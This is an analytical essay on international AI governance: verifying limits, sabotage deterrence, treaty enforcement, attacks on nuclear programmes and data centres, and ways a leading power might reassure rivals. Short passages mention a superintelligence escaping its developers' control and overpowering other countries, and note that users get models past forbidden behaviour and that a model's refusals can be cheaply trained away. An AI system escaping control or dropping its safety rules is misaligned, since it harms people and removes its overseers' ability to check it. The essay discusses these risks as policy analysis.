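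Records might also show that factories shipped more chips than members had declared, or that a site used more electricity than its declared work required. A government might keep delaying visits to one building while cooperating everywhere else. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, so members should agree beforehand how long a government has to provide one. In the example with a 12-month breakout, a three-month argument over access would use up half the time available for detection.

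The checks can also become inadequate even if every member obeys the rules. If algorithms improve or automated research becomes more capable, a secret project will need less time, and the old response plan may be too slow. Members would see this only if they regularly recalculated the breakout time and rehearsed their response. A country planning to cheat would make the same calculation and have good reason to wait until it could finish before the others responded.

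## Enforcing limits without starting a war

Members that discover a serious violation have to stop it before the violator gains supremacy, without causing the kind of war they hoped to prevent. Enforcement accounts for most of *e*, the risk that the limits themselves cause a war. Limits that are never enforced give little protection against supremacy, but enforcing them too violently may make war more likely than it would be in an open race.

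### Responses from mild to severe

| Response | What it could achieve | How it could escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of benefits, such as shared computing power | Makes cheating expensive from the first day | The violator leaves the regime and races openly |
| Sanctions | Put pressure on the whole economy and give talks a chance | The violator cuts off trade in return, or decides it has little left to lose |
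| Cutting off chips | Stops a project from growing | The violator tries to seize or blockade the supply |
| Cyberattack | Delays a project, probably without deaths | The damage spreads to civilian services, or looks like preparation for war |
| Covert damage to equipment or buildings | Causes a delay that both governments can pretend was an accident | Someone dies, or the truth comes out and the victim feels it must retaliate |
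| Strikes on data centres | Destroy chips that may take years to replace | The victim strikes back, perhaps with nuclear weapons |

The milder responses work best before a project starts, when a government that depends on foreign trade may decide that cheating is not worth losing that trade. They may be too slow to stop a project already under way. If a secret project needs 12 months to catch up with the frontier and members find it after six, they have six months left to stop it. Sanctions usually take years to change a government's policy, and sometimes never do. Cutting off chips is slow too, because the violator can keep using the ones it has.

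Cyberattacks and missiles act faster, but they also only delay a violator. They can destroy chips, but the violator's researchers will remember their methods, and copies of its models will probably survive elsewhere. Unless the violator gives in after the first attack, members have to attack again.

If an attack is secret, the victim can blame an accident and more easily avoid retaliating. But other governments get no warning against cheating, and the victim may not learn which of its activities provoked the attack.

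### Sabotage deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage already restrains the leading powers, without any treaty. Their argument has four main assumptions: governments will see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as a threat to their survival, they will notice it coming, they will be able to damage the project, and the rival will not be able to protect it at an acceptable cost.

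The paper argues that a rival's superintelligence would endanger everyone if the rival lost control of it, and every other country if the rival kept control. A government that doubts alignment risk can still accept the first assumption because of the second danger.

They call sabotage deterrence the "default" because they consider spying and sabotage fairly easy. Frontier AI needs enormous data centres, which nobody can currently defend against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as on the surface and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and saboteurs could still interfere during construction. A government that bids for supremacy must therefore expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished, and deterrence only requires governments to understand this.

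The threat of sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence, in which a state promises to punish an attack after it happens. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare sabotage deterrence to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The attacks on Iran are therefore a fair test of the idea.

Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect this deterrence to stay stable by itself. They want governments to agree on an escalation ladder so that neither side mistakes a mild step for a severe one. The ladder would run from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to missile strikes and wider war. They also want governments to rely on cyberattacks where possible, place large data centres far from cities, and use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. Governments would also agree not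 to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

The three authors are sceptical of a voluntary moratorium because they expect states to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. But they intend the standoff to be temporary, and hope it will give governments a reason to accept inspections. Sabotage deterrence could therefore lead to a restraint regime or be used to enforce one.

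### Criticisms and replies

A nuclear explosion leaves no doubt that someone has attacked, whereas an AI project becomes dangerous gradually. A leader could add chips and automate research in small steps, none of them large enough to justify sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they have named a threshold, which is fully autonomous AI research by a huge fleet of AI systems. They also argue that threats can work without exact thresholds. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that limit. Governments could clarify their thresholds in talks, and early, mild sabotage would show what they will not tolerate.

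David Abecassis of MIRI objects that autonomous research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that under most projections it would take months or years, and that inspections would let governments agree on earlier thresholds if necessary. But outsiders would struggle to see when a project had crossed the threshold. A laboratory where AI does 90% of the research may look much like one where AI does all of it, although the second could move far faster. This makes the comparison with cyberattacks imperfect, because everyone would notice if the American power grid failed.

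In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) worries mainly that governments could misjudge a rival's progress, and so miss a real bid for supremacy or attack a harmless project. He points out that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals. Progress might also come in sudden bursts, or be spread over many laboratories. Spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its technology, so the monitoring itself could raise tensions.

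A hypothetical example shows how common the second mistake might be. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is bidding for supremacy. Spies would detect a real bid 90% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. The probability that an alarm is real is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%.

About two alarms in three would be false. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without their doctrine, and that inspections would reduce it. If inspections cut the false-positive rate to 1%, only about one alarm in six would be false. This supports their case for inspections, but it also suggests that sabotage deterrence is much more dangerous without an agreement than with one. Governments that have prepared to sabotage each other will also be more likely to act on a false alarm.

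A leader could try to escape the threat by burying its data centres or spreading its training over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja think that protecting everything would take so much time and money that the leader would fall behind. They argue that if a government did it anyway and refused all talks and inspections, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions. That inference has become weaker since 2026, when Iran bombed commercial data centres in neighbouring countries, because any company may now want to protect its data centres, whether or not its government seeks supremacy.

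Critics also doubt that the threat would deter a determined government. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND argue that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose rival destroys the project, so it might as well try. In the earlier comparison of joining with racing, supremacy was worth 1 to a government and a balance of power 0.6. Let *s* be the probability that sabotage succeeds and *c* the extra cost to the victim, beyond the failure of its bid. Leaving aside the risk of war, the government does better to try whenever

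(1 − *s*) × 0.4 > *s* × *c*.

If a state loses nothing extra when its bid for supremacy is sabotaged, it does better by trying unless the sabotage is certain to succeed. Deterring the bid requires an extra loss of at least 0.1 if sabotage has an 80% chance of success, and at least 0.4 if it has a 50% chance. Destroyed chips and buildings would account for some of this loss. Members of a regime could add to it by withdrawing trade and shared computing power, which is a reason to combine mild responses with severe ones.

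Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even against a government that refuses to stop. It could push the government towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on defence. This falls short of claiming that sabotage will prevent a bid for supremacy, but a delay could still keep the follower close enough to feel safe.

Rehman and his colleagues call the threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja see the bid for supremacy as the real aggression and consider sabotage a form of self-defence. A state whose data centres are sabotaged is unlikely to agree, particularly if they also serve its hospitals and banks.

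### Delaney's estimate

Delaney put numbers on the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an article from his own newsletter that IAPS republished. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the follower, though he thinks Russia might have more reason to attack, because it cannot compete in AI. His estimate has three steps:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%). He expects Chinese officials to understand AI better as it advances, but they may still find talk of supremacy too speculative.
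2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%). It could not rely on an American promise to respect its independence. On the other hand, it might fear retaliation or hope to catch up, and missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects would break with normal conduct between states.
3. If both happen, the United States backs down rather than risk a third world war (60%). American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about supremacy, and China would probably accept limits on its own AI in return. But American leaders might regard backing down as weakness, or think that China was bluffing.

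Multiplying the three gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%.

Delaney describes this as the chance that such threats and attacks slow AI development by at least six months. It is not the probability of a war, and he leaves open whether the resulting standoff would last. His second step already includes a six-month delay, so his figures, read strictly, imply a 42% chance of a delay of at least six months and a 25% chance of both that delay and the United States backing down.

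They also imply a 17% chance that China's sabotage works and the United States does not back down. The two countries might then keep racing under constant cyberattack, but this is also the outcome most likely to start a war. If the sabotage works, the United States would give way in three cases out of five.

One of Delaney's reasons for the first step is that an American superintelligence might escape control and overpower China too. Chinese leaders who doubt alignment risk would ignore that possibility. If their doubts reduced the first probability to 50%, the result would fall to 18%.

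### Violators and hold-outs under a treaty

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would add procedures to these threats. A member accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The governing council can order an inspection, and the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the member give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to military attacks on AI hardware.

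Outside emergencies, members must try trade restrictions, visa bans and similar measures before protective actions. Any attack must be necessary and proportionate, and must not be used to seize territory or overthrow a government. The attacker must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate against a measured attack or treat it as a provocation. MIRI's team explains that treaties often leave such threats unspoken, but that writing them down makes the consequences of cheating clearer and allows rules against misuse.

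These procedures would be most useful in a dispute with a smaller country. They are much weaker between the United States and China, because each can use its council veto to block inspections of its own sites and findings that it broke the rules. The draft lets a member with "credible evidence" attack first and face the council's review afterwards, but an attacker with a seat could block criticism in that review too. In a dispute between the two powers, the most dangerous kind, each would rely on its own judgement, as it would under sabotage deterrence. The treaty would still help, because both would know in advance which activities might provoke an attack.

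The draft justifies protective actions by citing the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which concerns defence against an armed attack. A government that was only training a model would probably deny that this was comparable to an armed attack, and many other governments might agree.

Countries outside the agreement, including those that have left it, are also subject to protective actions. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes making membership attractive first. Members would get access to shared computing clusters, and richer countries would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Members would deny chips to countries that stayed out, and could also ban imports of their AI services. If one of these countries still moved towards superintelligence, members would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling its hardware.

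The team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with states that pursue dangerous technology, but both are discouraging. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, and Iran's enemies have attacked its programme repeatedly without ending it. Denying chips to hold-outs is more likely to work, because only a few companies can make them and the hold-outs' existing chips will gradually wear out.

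A government that fears only another country's military supremacy can leave most countries that reject the limits alone. A small state with a few thousand chips has little prospect of military supremacy, and bombing it would add to the risk of war without protecting the balance of power. The exception is a small state that secretly hosts a project for a leading power. MIRI's team, by contrast, cannot ignore any country, because it believes that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone.

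### Force against a nuclear power

If an attack on a weak state fails, the attacker can usually try again. A nuclear power can retaliate disastrously even after a successful attack, so the attacker has to rely on it not to. It may retaliate if it mistakes a conventional attack for a nuclear one, and Delaney notes that China does not appear to have long-range missiles that the United States could be sure were non-nuclear.

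Cyberattacks avoid this mistake but can cause others. If an attack on a data centre's power supply also blacked out a nearby air base, the victim could reasonably suspect that the base was the real target.

Members would therefore use force mainly against countries that could not hit back hard. This would give hold-outs without nuclear weapons a new reason to acquire them. The regime's threats would also be most credible against small countries, whose violations are less likely to threaten the balance of power.

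### Attacks on nuclear programmes

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. The UN Security Council condemned the raid, but Iraq, which was already fighting Iran, did not strike back at the time. France never rebuilt the reactor, but Saddam Hussein's government began a much larger secret effort to enrich uranium, and inspectors discovered its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought one closer, partly because Osirak had been open to international inspectors and was poorly suited to making bomb material in secret.

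Stuxnet is the best-known attempt to do the same with software. The United States and Israel reportedly used this computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Outside experts estimate that Iran lost about 1,000 of them around 2010. Iran replaced them, and the effect on its nuclear programme was probably small, with estimates of the delay ranging from almost nothing to about two years. The worm also spread to computers in other countries. The escalation was mild. Iran did not respond with open force, though American officials later blamed Iranian hackers for a series of attacks on American banks.

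The attacks of 2025 used far more force. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear and military sites on 13 June, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American air base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped after 12 days. According to Aaj TV's *US intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, American intelligence agencies thought before the attacks that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards, they thought it would need nine months to a year, so the attacks delayed a possible bomb by roughly six months.

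On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and this time they killed Iran's supreme leader. Iran struck its Gulf neighbours and choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Two months into the war, the American estimate of how long Iran needed to build a nuclear bomb had not changed. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, was not surprised, because the American strikes had concentrated on other targets. He also thought Iran's enriched uranium was probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach.

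The bombing also made the programme harder to monitor. Iran declared a new enrichment plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) shows that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in 2025. According to Aaj TV, inspectors could not account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

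Iran has always denied wanting nuclear weapons, but the attacks may have strengthened Iranians who do want them. *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, reported in September that members of parliament had submitted a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November they were debating withdrawal and a possible change in nuclear doctrine, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's political, religious leaders shift positions to support nuclear weapons* describes a similar change among the country's leaders, though an Israeli newspaper is not a neutral source on Iran's intentions.

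If attacks on an AI project also gained about six months each, holding it back for ten years would take about 20 of them. Against a nuclear power, even a 1% risk of nuclear war each time would add up to

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

That is higher than the top estimate of 14% for the risk of war in an unrestrained race. Repeated attacks are therefore a poor way to enforce limits on a nuclear power. A single attack might be worth the risk if it led to a settlement.

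An AI project needs thousands of working chips in large buildings, which are much harder to bury than a nuclear programme's few hundred kilograms of uranium. But AI models are easier to copy and hide than uranium. A strike could therefore delay the next model without eliminating existing ones.

### Data centres in the Iran war

Data centres are already military targets. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region by the summer, including one in Iran.

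Goldman describes physical attacks on data centres as new in 2026. Forever Wars' *When The War Goes AI, The Data Centers Will Be Targets* dates the first to an Iranian attack on a Microsoft data centre in Beersheba, Israel, in June 2025. That earlier case is less certain, because most coverage treats the Amazon attacks as the first.

When Iran attacked Amazon's Bahrain data centre again on 21 July, it accused Amazon of providing cloud services to American military intelligence, Goldman reports. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* cites Iranian state media, which called the attack a response to the American bombing of an unfinished nuclear plant. Neither reason had anything to do with slowing AI research. The attacks show that data centres are vulnerable, but not that bombing them would stop a bid for supremacy.

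They also show how the damage might spread. The United Arab Emirates and Bahrain suffered because they hosted an American company's computers, so other countries may be reluctant if a restraint regime asks them to host data centres for the leading powers. Goldman quotes insurance specialists who say that little can be done to protect such buildings against bombs and drones, and that some clients are reconsidering building them. Cloud companies can usually move work from a damaged data centre to another one, which keeps customers' services running but would also help a violator to continue after an attack.

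### Design choices that may lower the danger

Members could agree in advance which violations permit which responses. For example, a late declaration might cost a member some of its chips, an undeclared cluster of 10,000 H100s might bring sanctions, and only a refusal to shut down a prohibited frontier training run might permit a cyberattack. This would make it harder for a government to stumble into a war over a minor offence. However, a government that wants to cheat could stay just below each threshold. Fixed thresholds could also leave the other members, after a violation, having to either attack when they would rather wait or reveal that they had been bluffing.

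A warning before any attack would give the accused country time to admit inspectors, correct a mistake or evacuate its staff. The channel for serious AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to open in 2026 could carry such warnings. But a violator could use the time to copy its models, move its chips or strike first. The accused country may also ignore the warning. Delaney points out that many of China's past "final warnings" led to very little.

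Hendrycks and his co-authors want large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Delaney suggests that those who favour sabotage deterrence should also keep them away from critical military and civilian infrastructure. Attacks on such isolated sites would be less likely to start a nuclear war, but governments might be more willing to carry them out because they would do less harm. Separating military from civilian computing would be difficult, because the American armed forces rent computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and a data centre can serve military and civilian customers at the same time. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, told Goldman that data centres "don't carry a sticker" to show that they hold military data.

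Delaney also suggests that supporters of sabotage deterrence stop short of the strongest possible cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what a project was doing and disable it without missiles. But weaker security would also help rivals steal the project's models, and criminals could exploit it too.

A shared off-switch, which Hendrycks and his co-authors mention briefly, would let members shut down a dangerous project quickly, without destroying anything, and reverse the shutdown if they had made a mistake. Armed forces would be reluctant to depend on chips that a rival could turn off at the start of a war, so they would probably ask to exempt their own chips. If those chips were exempt, members would need another way to restrain the projects most likely to bring military supremacy.

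## Reassuring rivals while no limits are in force

A leader that keeps developing AI can still try to convince its rivals that it will not use supremacy to destroy them. In February 2026 Patell and Guest set out how the United States might do this. They call the strategy "restraint", but "reassurance" is a clearer name because the strategy limits only what a government does with AI, not how capable the AI becomes.

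Patell and Guest argue that the United States would benefit most from such reassurance, because the purpose is to spare it a war, though some Americans would see it as a favour to their adversaries. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war. Patell and Guest also think the strategy matters even if private companies build the AI, because foreign governments may not distinguish the companies from the state. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American power.

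### Promises with a cost attached

A promise is weak evidence of good intentions if a government loses nothing by making or breaking it, since a government planning an attack would make it too. Patell and Guest consider four ways to attach such a loss to a promise.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty, with the government's reputation at stake |
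| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Money for research on making AI obey a rule against attacking other states |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | A commitment to fund that research every year |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it gets the money back if it keeps the promise | Assets left with a third party |

A hypothetical example shows why sunk and instalment costs do not work here. Suppose that destroying its rivals would be worth 10 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a peaceful one, and that either would lose 3 in a preventive war. The peaceful leader would pay up to 3 for a signal that prevented the war. The aggressive leader would pay up to 13, because it would avoid the war and later gain the 10. Any signal expensive enough to deter the aggressive leader would already deter the peaceful one, so the follower learns nothing from seeing the leader pay.

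Tying hands and reducible costs can work because the leader loses only if it attacks. The follower still cannot tell which kind of leader it faces, but it no longer needs to, because even an aggressive leader has no reason to attack if it would lose at least 10 by doing so.

A government that breaks a promise to a rival is unlikely to suffer much from the damage to its reputation. Voters may not punish their president for it, especially if their own country gains, and a country with military supremacy could ignore punishment from abroad. Patell and Guest think reputation would still matter somewhat, because leaders might prefer running an admired and prosperous country to ruling the world as tyrants, but they doubt that this would be enough by itself.

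### Why a rival might still not believe them

Patell and Guest identify two problems, which together make the commitment problem worse. They call the first the power shift problem: a cost that looks large today may look trivial to a state with supremacy. Suppose the United States deposited assets worth 10% of its annual output with a third party, and AI then made its economy grow by 30% a year. After ten years the deposit would be worth

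10% / 1.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.7%

of annual output. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful. Patell and Guest suggest prized historical artefacts.

The type shift problem is that a government's intentions can change. New leaders take office, and existing ones may become more ambitious as supremacy comes within reach. In Patell and Guest's model, a follower that trusts the present leader still attacks unless

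*p* ≤ *c* / *V*,

where *p* is the chance that the leader later turns aggressive, *c* is what a preventive war would cost the follower, and *V* is what the follower would lose if the leader used its supremacy. If war would cost half as much as that loss, the follower tolerates a 50% chance of a change of heart. If it thinks it can fight a limited war at a tenth of the loss, it tolerates only 10%. A follower that expects an attack to be cheap therefore needs much more reassurance.

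The length of the leader's supremacy matters too. Suppose each American presidential election had a 10% chance of bringing in a government willing to destroy its rivals. Over five elections, the chance of at least one such government would be

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

It would be only 10% over a single election. A rival that expects to catch up within a few years can accept a promise it would not trust to last a generation.

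Regular diplomacy would help a little with the problem that intentions can change, because each meeting would give the rival new evidence of the leader's intentions. The leader would also learn whether the rival believed its promises. But meetings held today cannot show how a government would behave once nobody could resist it.

### Rules for AI models

A country that leads in AI could try to make an attack on its rivals impossible, rather than more harmful to itself. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The country's AI might lack the abilities an attack requires, such as designing decisive new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or it might have these abilities but refuse to use them, even if its own government ordered it to.

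They suggest beginning with model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how an AI system should behave. American developers could write respect for sovereignty into them, in line with US pledges in the UN Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Even a rule that officials could later remove would be a modest signal.

Turning the rule into a guarantee would be much harder. Users still get models to do things their developers have forbidden, and anyone who holds a copy of a model can cheaply train it to stop refusing. Rivals would need to confirm that the known models obeyed the rule and that no secret model existed. That would require much the same intrusive checks as a treaty. A model that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that an army turned into weapons. It might also help build a successor without the rule. Patell and Guest consider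 models that pass the rule on to every later generation, but warn that the same technique could make mistaken or malicious rules permanent.

A government that doubts alignment risk expects developers to control their AI. It should therefore believe that they can make a model refuse to attack another country, but also that they can make it agree again whenever the government asks. The rule can then reassure rivals only to the extent that it is hard to change.

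One such obstacle could be special chips that limit what a model can do. Engineers have proposed them, though they might take several years to develop. If rivals could verify that these chips kept dangerous abilities out of every powerful American model, the United States would have accepted a form of capability restraint, whatever it called the policy.

### Checks on the government

Patell and Guest also propose making it harder for American officials to order an attack. A president could appoint commanders and ministers with a record of caution in using force. The government could publish its procedure for changing the rules in an AI model's specification, and limit access to any version of the model that lacks those rules.

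Weapons invented with AI would probably fall under special access programmes, which protect the Pentagon's most sensitive secrets. The defence secretary can restrict reports on some of these programmes to a handful of people in Congress. Patell and Guest suggest ending that power for weapons derived from AI. They would also tighten the rules on covert action, which let a president tell only a small group of congressional leaders about an operation, or delay telling anyone in Congress.

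A stronger check would be a law requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. It would need careful wording to cover attacks by AI-controlled weapons, which might involve no soldiers and end in an afternoon. A bill introduced in 2014 might have missed such attacks, because it covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, or that the president expects to last that long. Recent practice is also discouraging, because American administrations have maintained that they did not need congressional approval for air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025.

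These measures could even backfire. Beijing might take a sudden new law on AI-derived weapons as a sign that the United States was about to have some. Foreign governments can also read American laws without being able to see whether officials in a secret programme obey them.

### Deposits, locks and switches

Patell and Guest describe three more speculative devices. One is an escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the leader forfeits if it breaks its promise. They think AI chips would suit this well. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country outside its control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. Because the chips would be useful where they were, they could stay there indefinitely, so the United States could not simply wait for their return and then attack. It might try to recapture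 the chips by force, but it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked its rival, which is harder than attacking the rival alone.

Another device is the active shield, a weapon locked so that it works only in response to aggression. A leader might try to unlock its shields by faking an attack on itself, while a rival might jam their sensors so that they stayed locked during a real one. A lock that disabled a missile when it entered the rival's airspace would be simpler, because it would only have to track the missile's location. The locks would have to cover most of the leader's arsenal, and rivals would have to be sure that the leader was not building unlocked replacements.

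Active shields do not remove the worry about missile defence. Thousands of interceptors would make a first strike safer for the attacker, as Pimpale's plan shows, even though an interceptor fires only at missiles already in flight and so seems to meet the definition of a shield. The locks would reassure a rival only if they covered the missiles, drones and cyberweapons that the leader would use to strike first.

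The last device, automatic degradation, would punish the leader without anyone having to decide to. For example, a switch might cut the power to American military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if a participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But a false alarm that disables a country's defences is much more dangerous than one that restores sanctions, and an enemy could cause it deliberately with forged evidence.

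Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such devices today, and are not sure it should. They include the idea in case the danger of preventive war becomes great enough for governments to consider drastic measures.

### When partial reassurance is enough

A leader's promises don't have to be perfect if the rival is unsure that it is in danger. In the earlier worked example, a follower attacked if it saw more than about a 26% chance that supremacy was possible and that the leader would get it and use it to destroy the follower. The table shows how far reassurance must lower the follower's estimate of hostile intentions to prevent an attack.

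| Follower's confidence that supremacy is possible, and that the leader will get it | Follower attacks if it puts the chance of hostile use above |
|---|---|
| 65% each | 61% |
| 80% each | 40% |
| 90% each | 32% |
| Certain of both | 26% |

In the first row, a modest step that lowered the follower's fear of hostile use from 65% to 60% would prevent an attack. If the follower later becomes 90% sure that the leader will gain supremacy, and that supremacy is possible, the leader must bring that fear down to 32% to prevent one. By then the leader's promises are also harder to believe. Reassurance therefore works best early and becomes less reliable as supremacy approaches. A leader that intends to reassure its rivals should start with the measures that take years, such as moving chips abroad and developing ways to verify its models, while those rivals can still punish it for breaking its word.

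Reassurance can lower the risk of war, but it does not stop one country from gaining supremacy. A follower that wrongly trusts the leader may avoid a war and lose its independence a few years later. Followers should give little weight to speeches and more to steps the leader cannot quickly reverse, and they should not reduce their second-strike forces in return for either.

### Restraint as a foreign policy

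*AI and Grand Strategy*, written by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses "restraint" in yet another sense. In American foreign policy debates, the word means keeping fewer military commitments abroad and relying more on diplomacy and trade. Lonergan and Jensen argue that AI strengthens the case for this policy. They believe that nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure and that China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten American survival. In their view, a Chinese lead would matter only if it grew large enough to endanger the American homeland.

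Under one proposal, the United States would invest in computing power, data and energy at home, loosen domestic regulation and use less punitive trade policies. Drones could replace some soldiers and allow a smaller defence budget. This policy might calm Beijing because the United States would keep fewer forces abroad and put less pressure on China's chip supply. Beijing could also observe troops returning home more easily than a change in a president's intentions.

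But Lonergan and Jensen do not propose any pledge about how the United States would use supremacy, and their programme would speed up American AI. Their confidence depends on nuclear deterrence lasting, and a country that fears its rival's lead in AI doubts that it will. If American AI could find and destroy China's nuclear forces, the absence of American troops in Asia would do little to reassure Beijing. Their argument could also support limits on AI, though they do not use it that way, because if the United States would be secure even with China moderately ahead, Washington would risk less by accepting a ceiling that let China catch up.

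### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but they often describe the results differently. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu (2026) compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that they meant different things by the term. Washington presented the summit as a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented it as a new doctrine for relations between the two countries.

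Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Chinese record, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. It adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible.

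The American record is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Berkowitz reports that it describes the same dialogue and channel but uses "super intelligence" in their names, and that it says both sides agreed to use this term for AI. The Chinese list uses "AI" and mentions no such agreement. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the term does not show that the two governments are discussing systems far more capable than people.

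CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, and that he wanted it to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had announced who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. There appears to be no public record that the November round had taken place by early December.

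Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, AsiaOne reported. He spoke at one point of "any military decisions", but at others only of "major" actions or operations, which would leave smaller attacks to machines. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions no agreement on military AI. It records Xi's call to keep AI under human control and an agreement to draw up an action plan for strategic stability. Neither government has explained how the military rule would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

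The rule may usefully extend an older one. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Bessent's version would also cover conventional forces. It might prevent an AI system from starting a war by mistake. However, it would not protect a follower from a deliberate attack, because a human could order one.

| Item | Does it limit capability? | Does it reassure? | Does it help in a crisis? |
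|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | No | A little, if regular meetings show that intentions are stable | Indirectly, because officials get to know one another |
| AI incident channel | No | Hardly | Yes, once both sides settle what to report and who answers |
| Planned military memorandum | No | Hardly | Yes, once the armed forces conclude it |
| Exchange of testing methods | No, though shared tests could later help to check limits | A little | Hardly |
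| Human involvement in major military action | No | Very little, without a way to check it | Perhaps, if it stops machines from escalating by mistake |
| Action plan for strategic stability | Not on present evidence | It depends on the contents | It depends on the contents |

Other American actions that month were less reassuring. The new rule on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad took effect on the day the presidents met. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the chip curbs as a test of the improved relationship. At the same summit Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In his CNBC interview, Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington still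 seeks supremacy, though it wants to avoid accidents while pursuing it.

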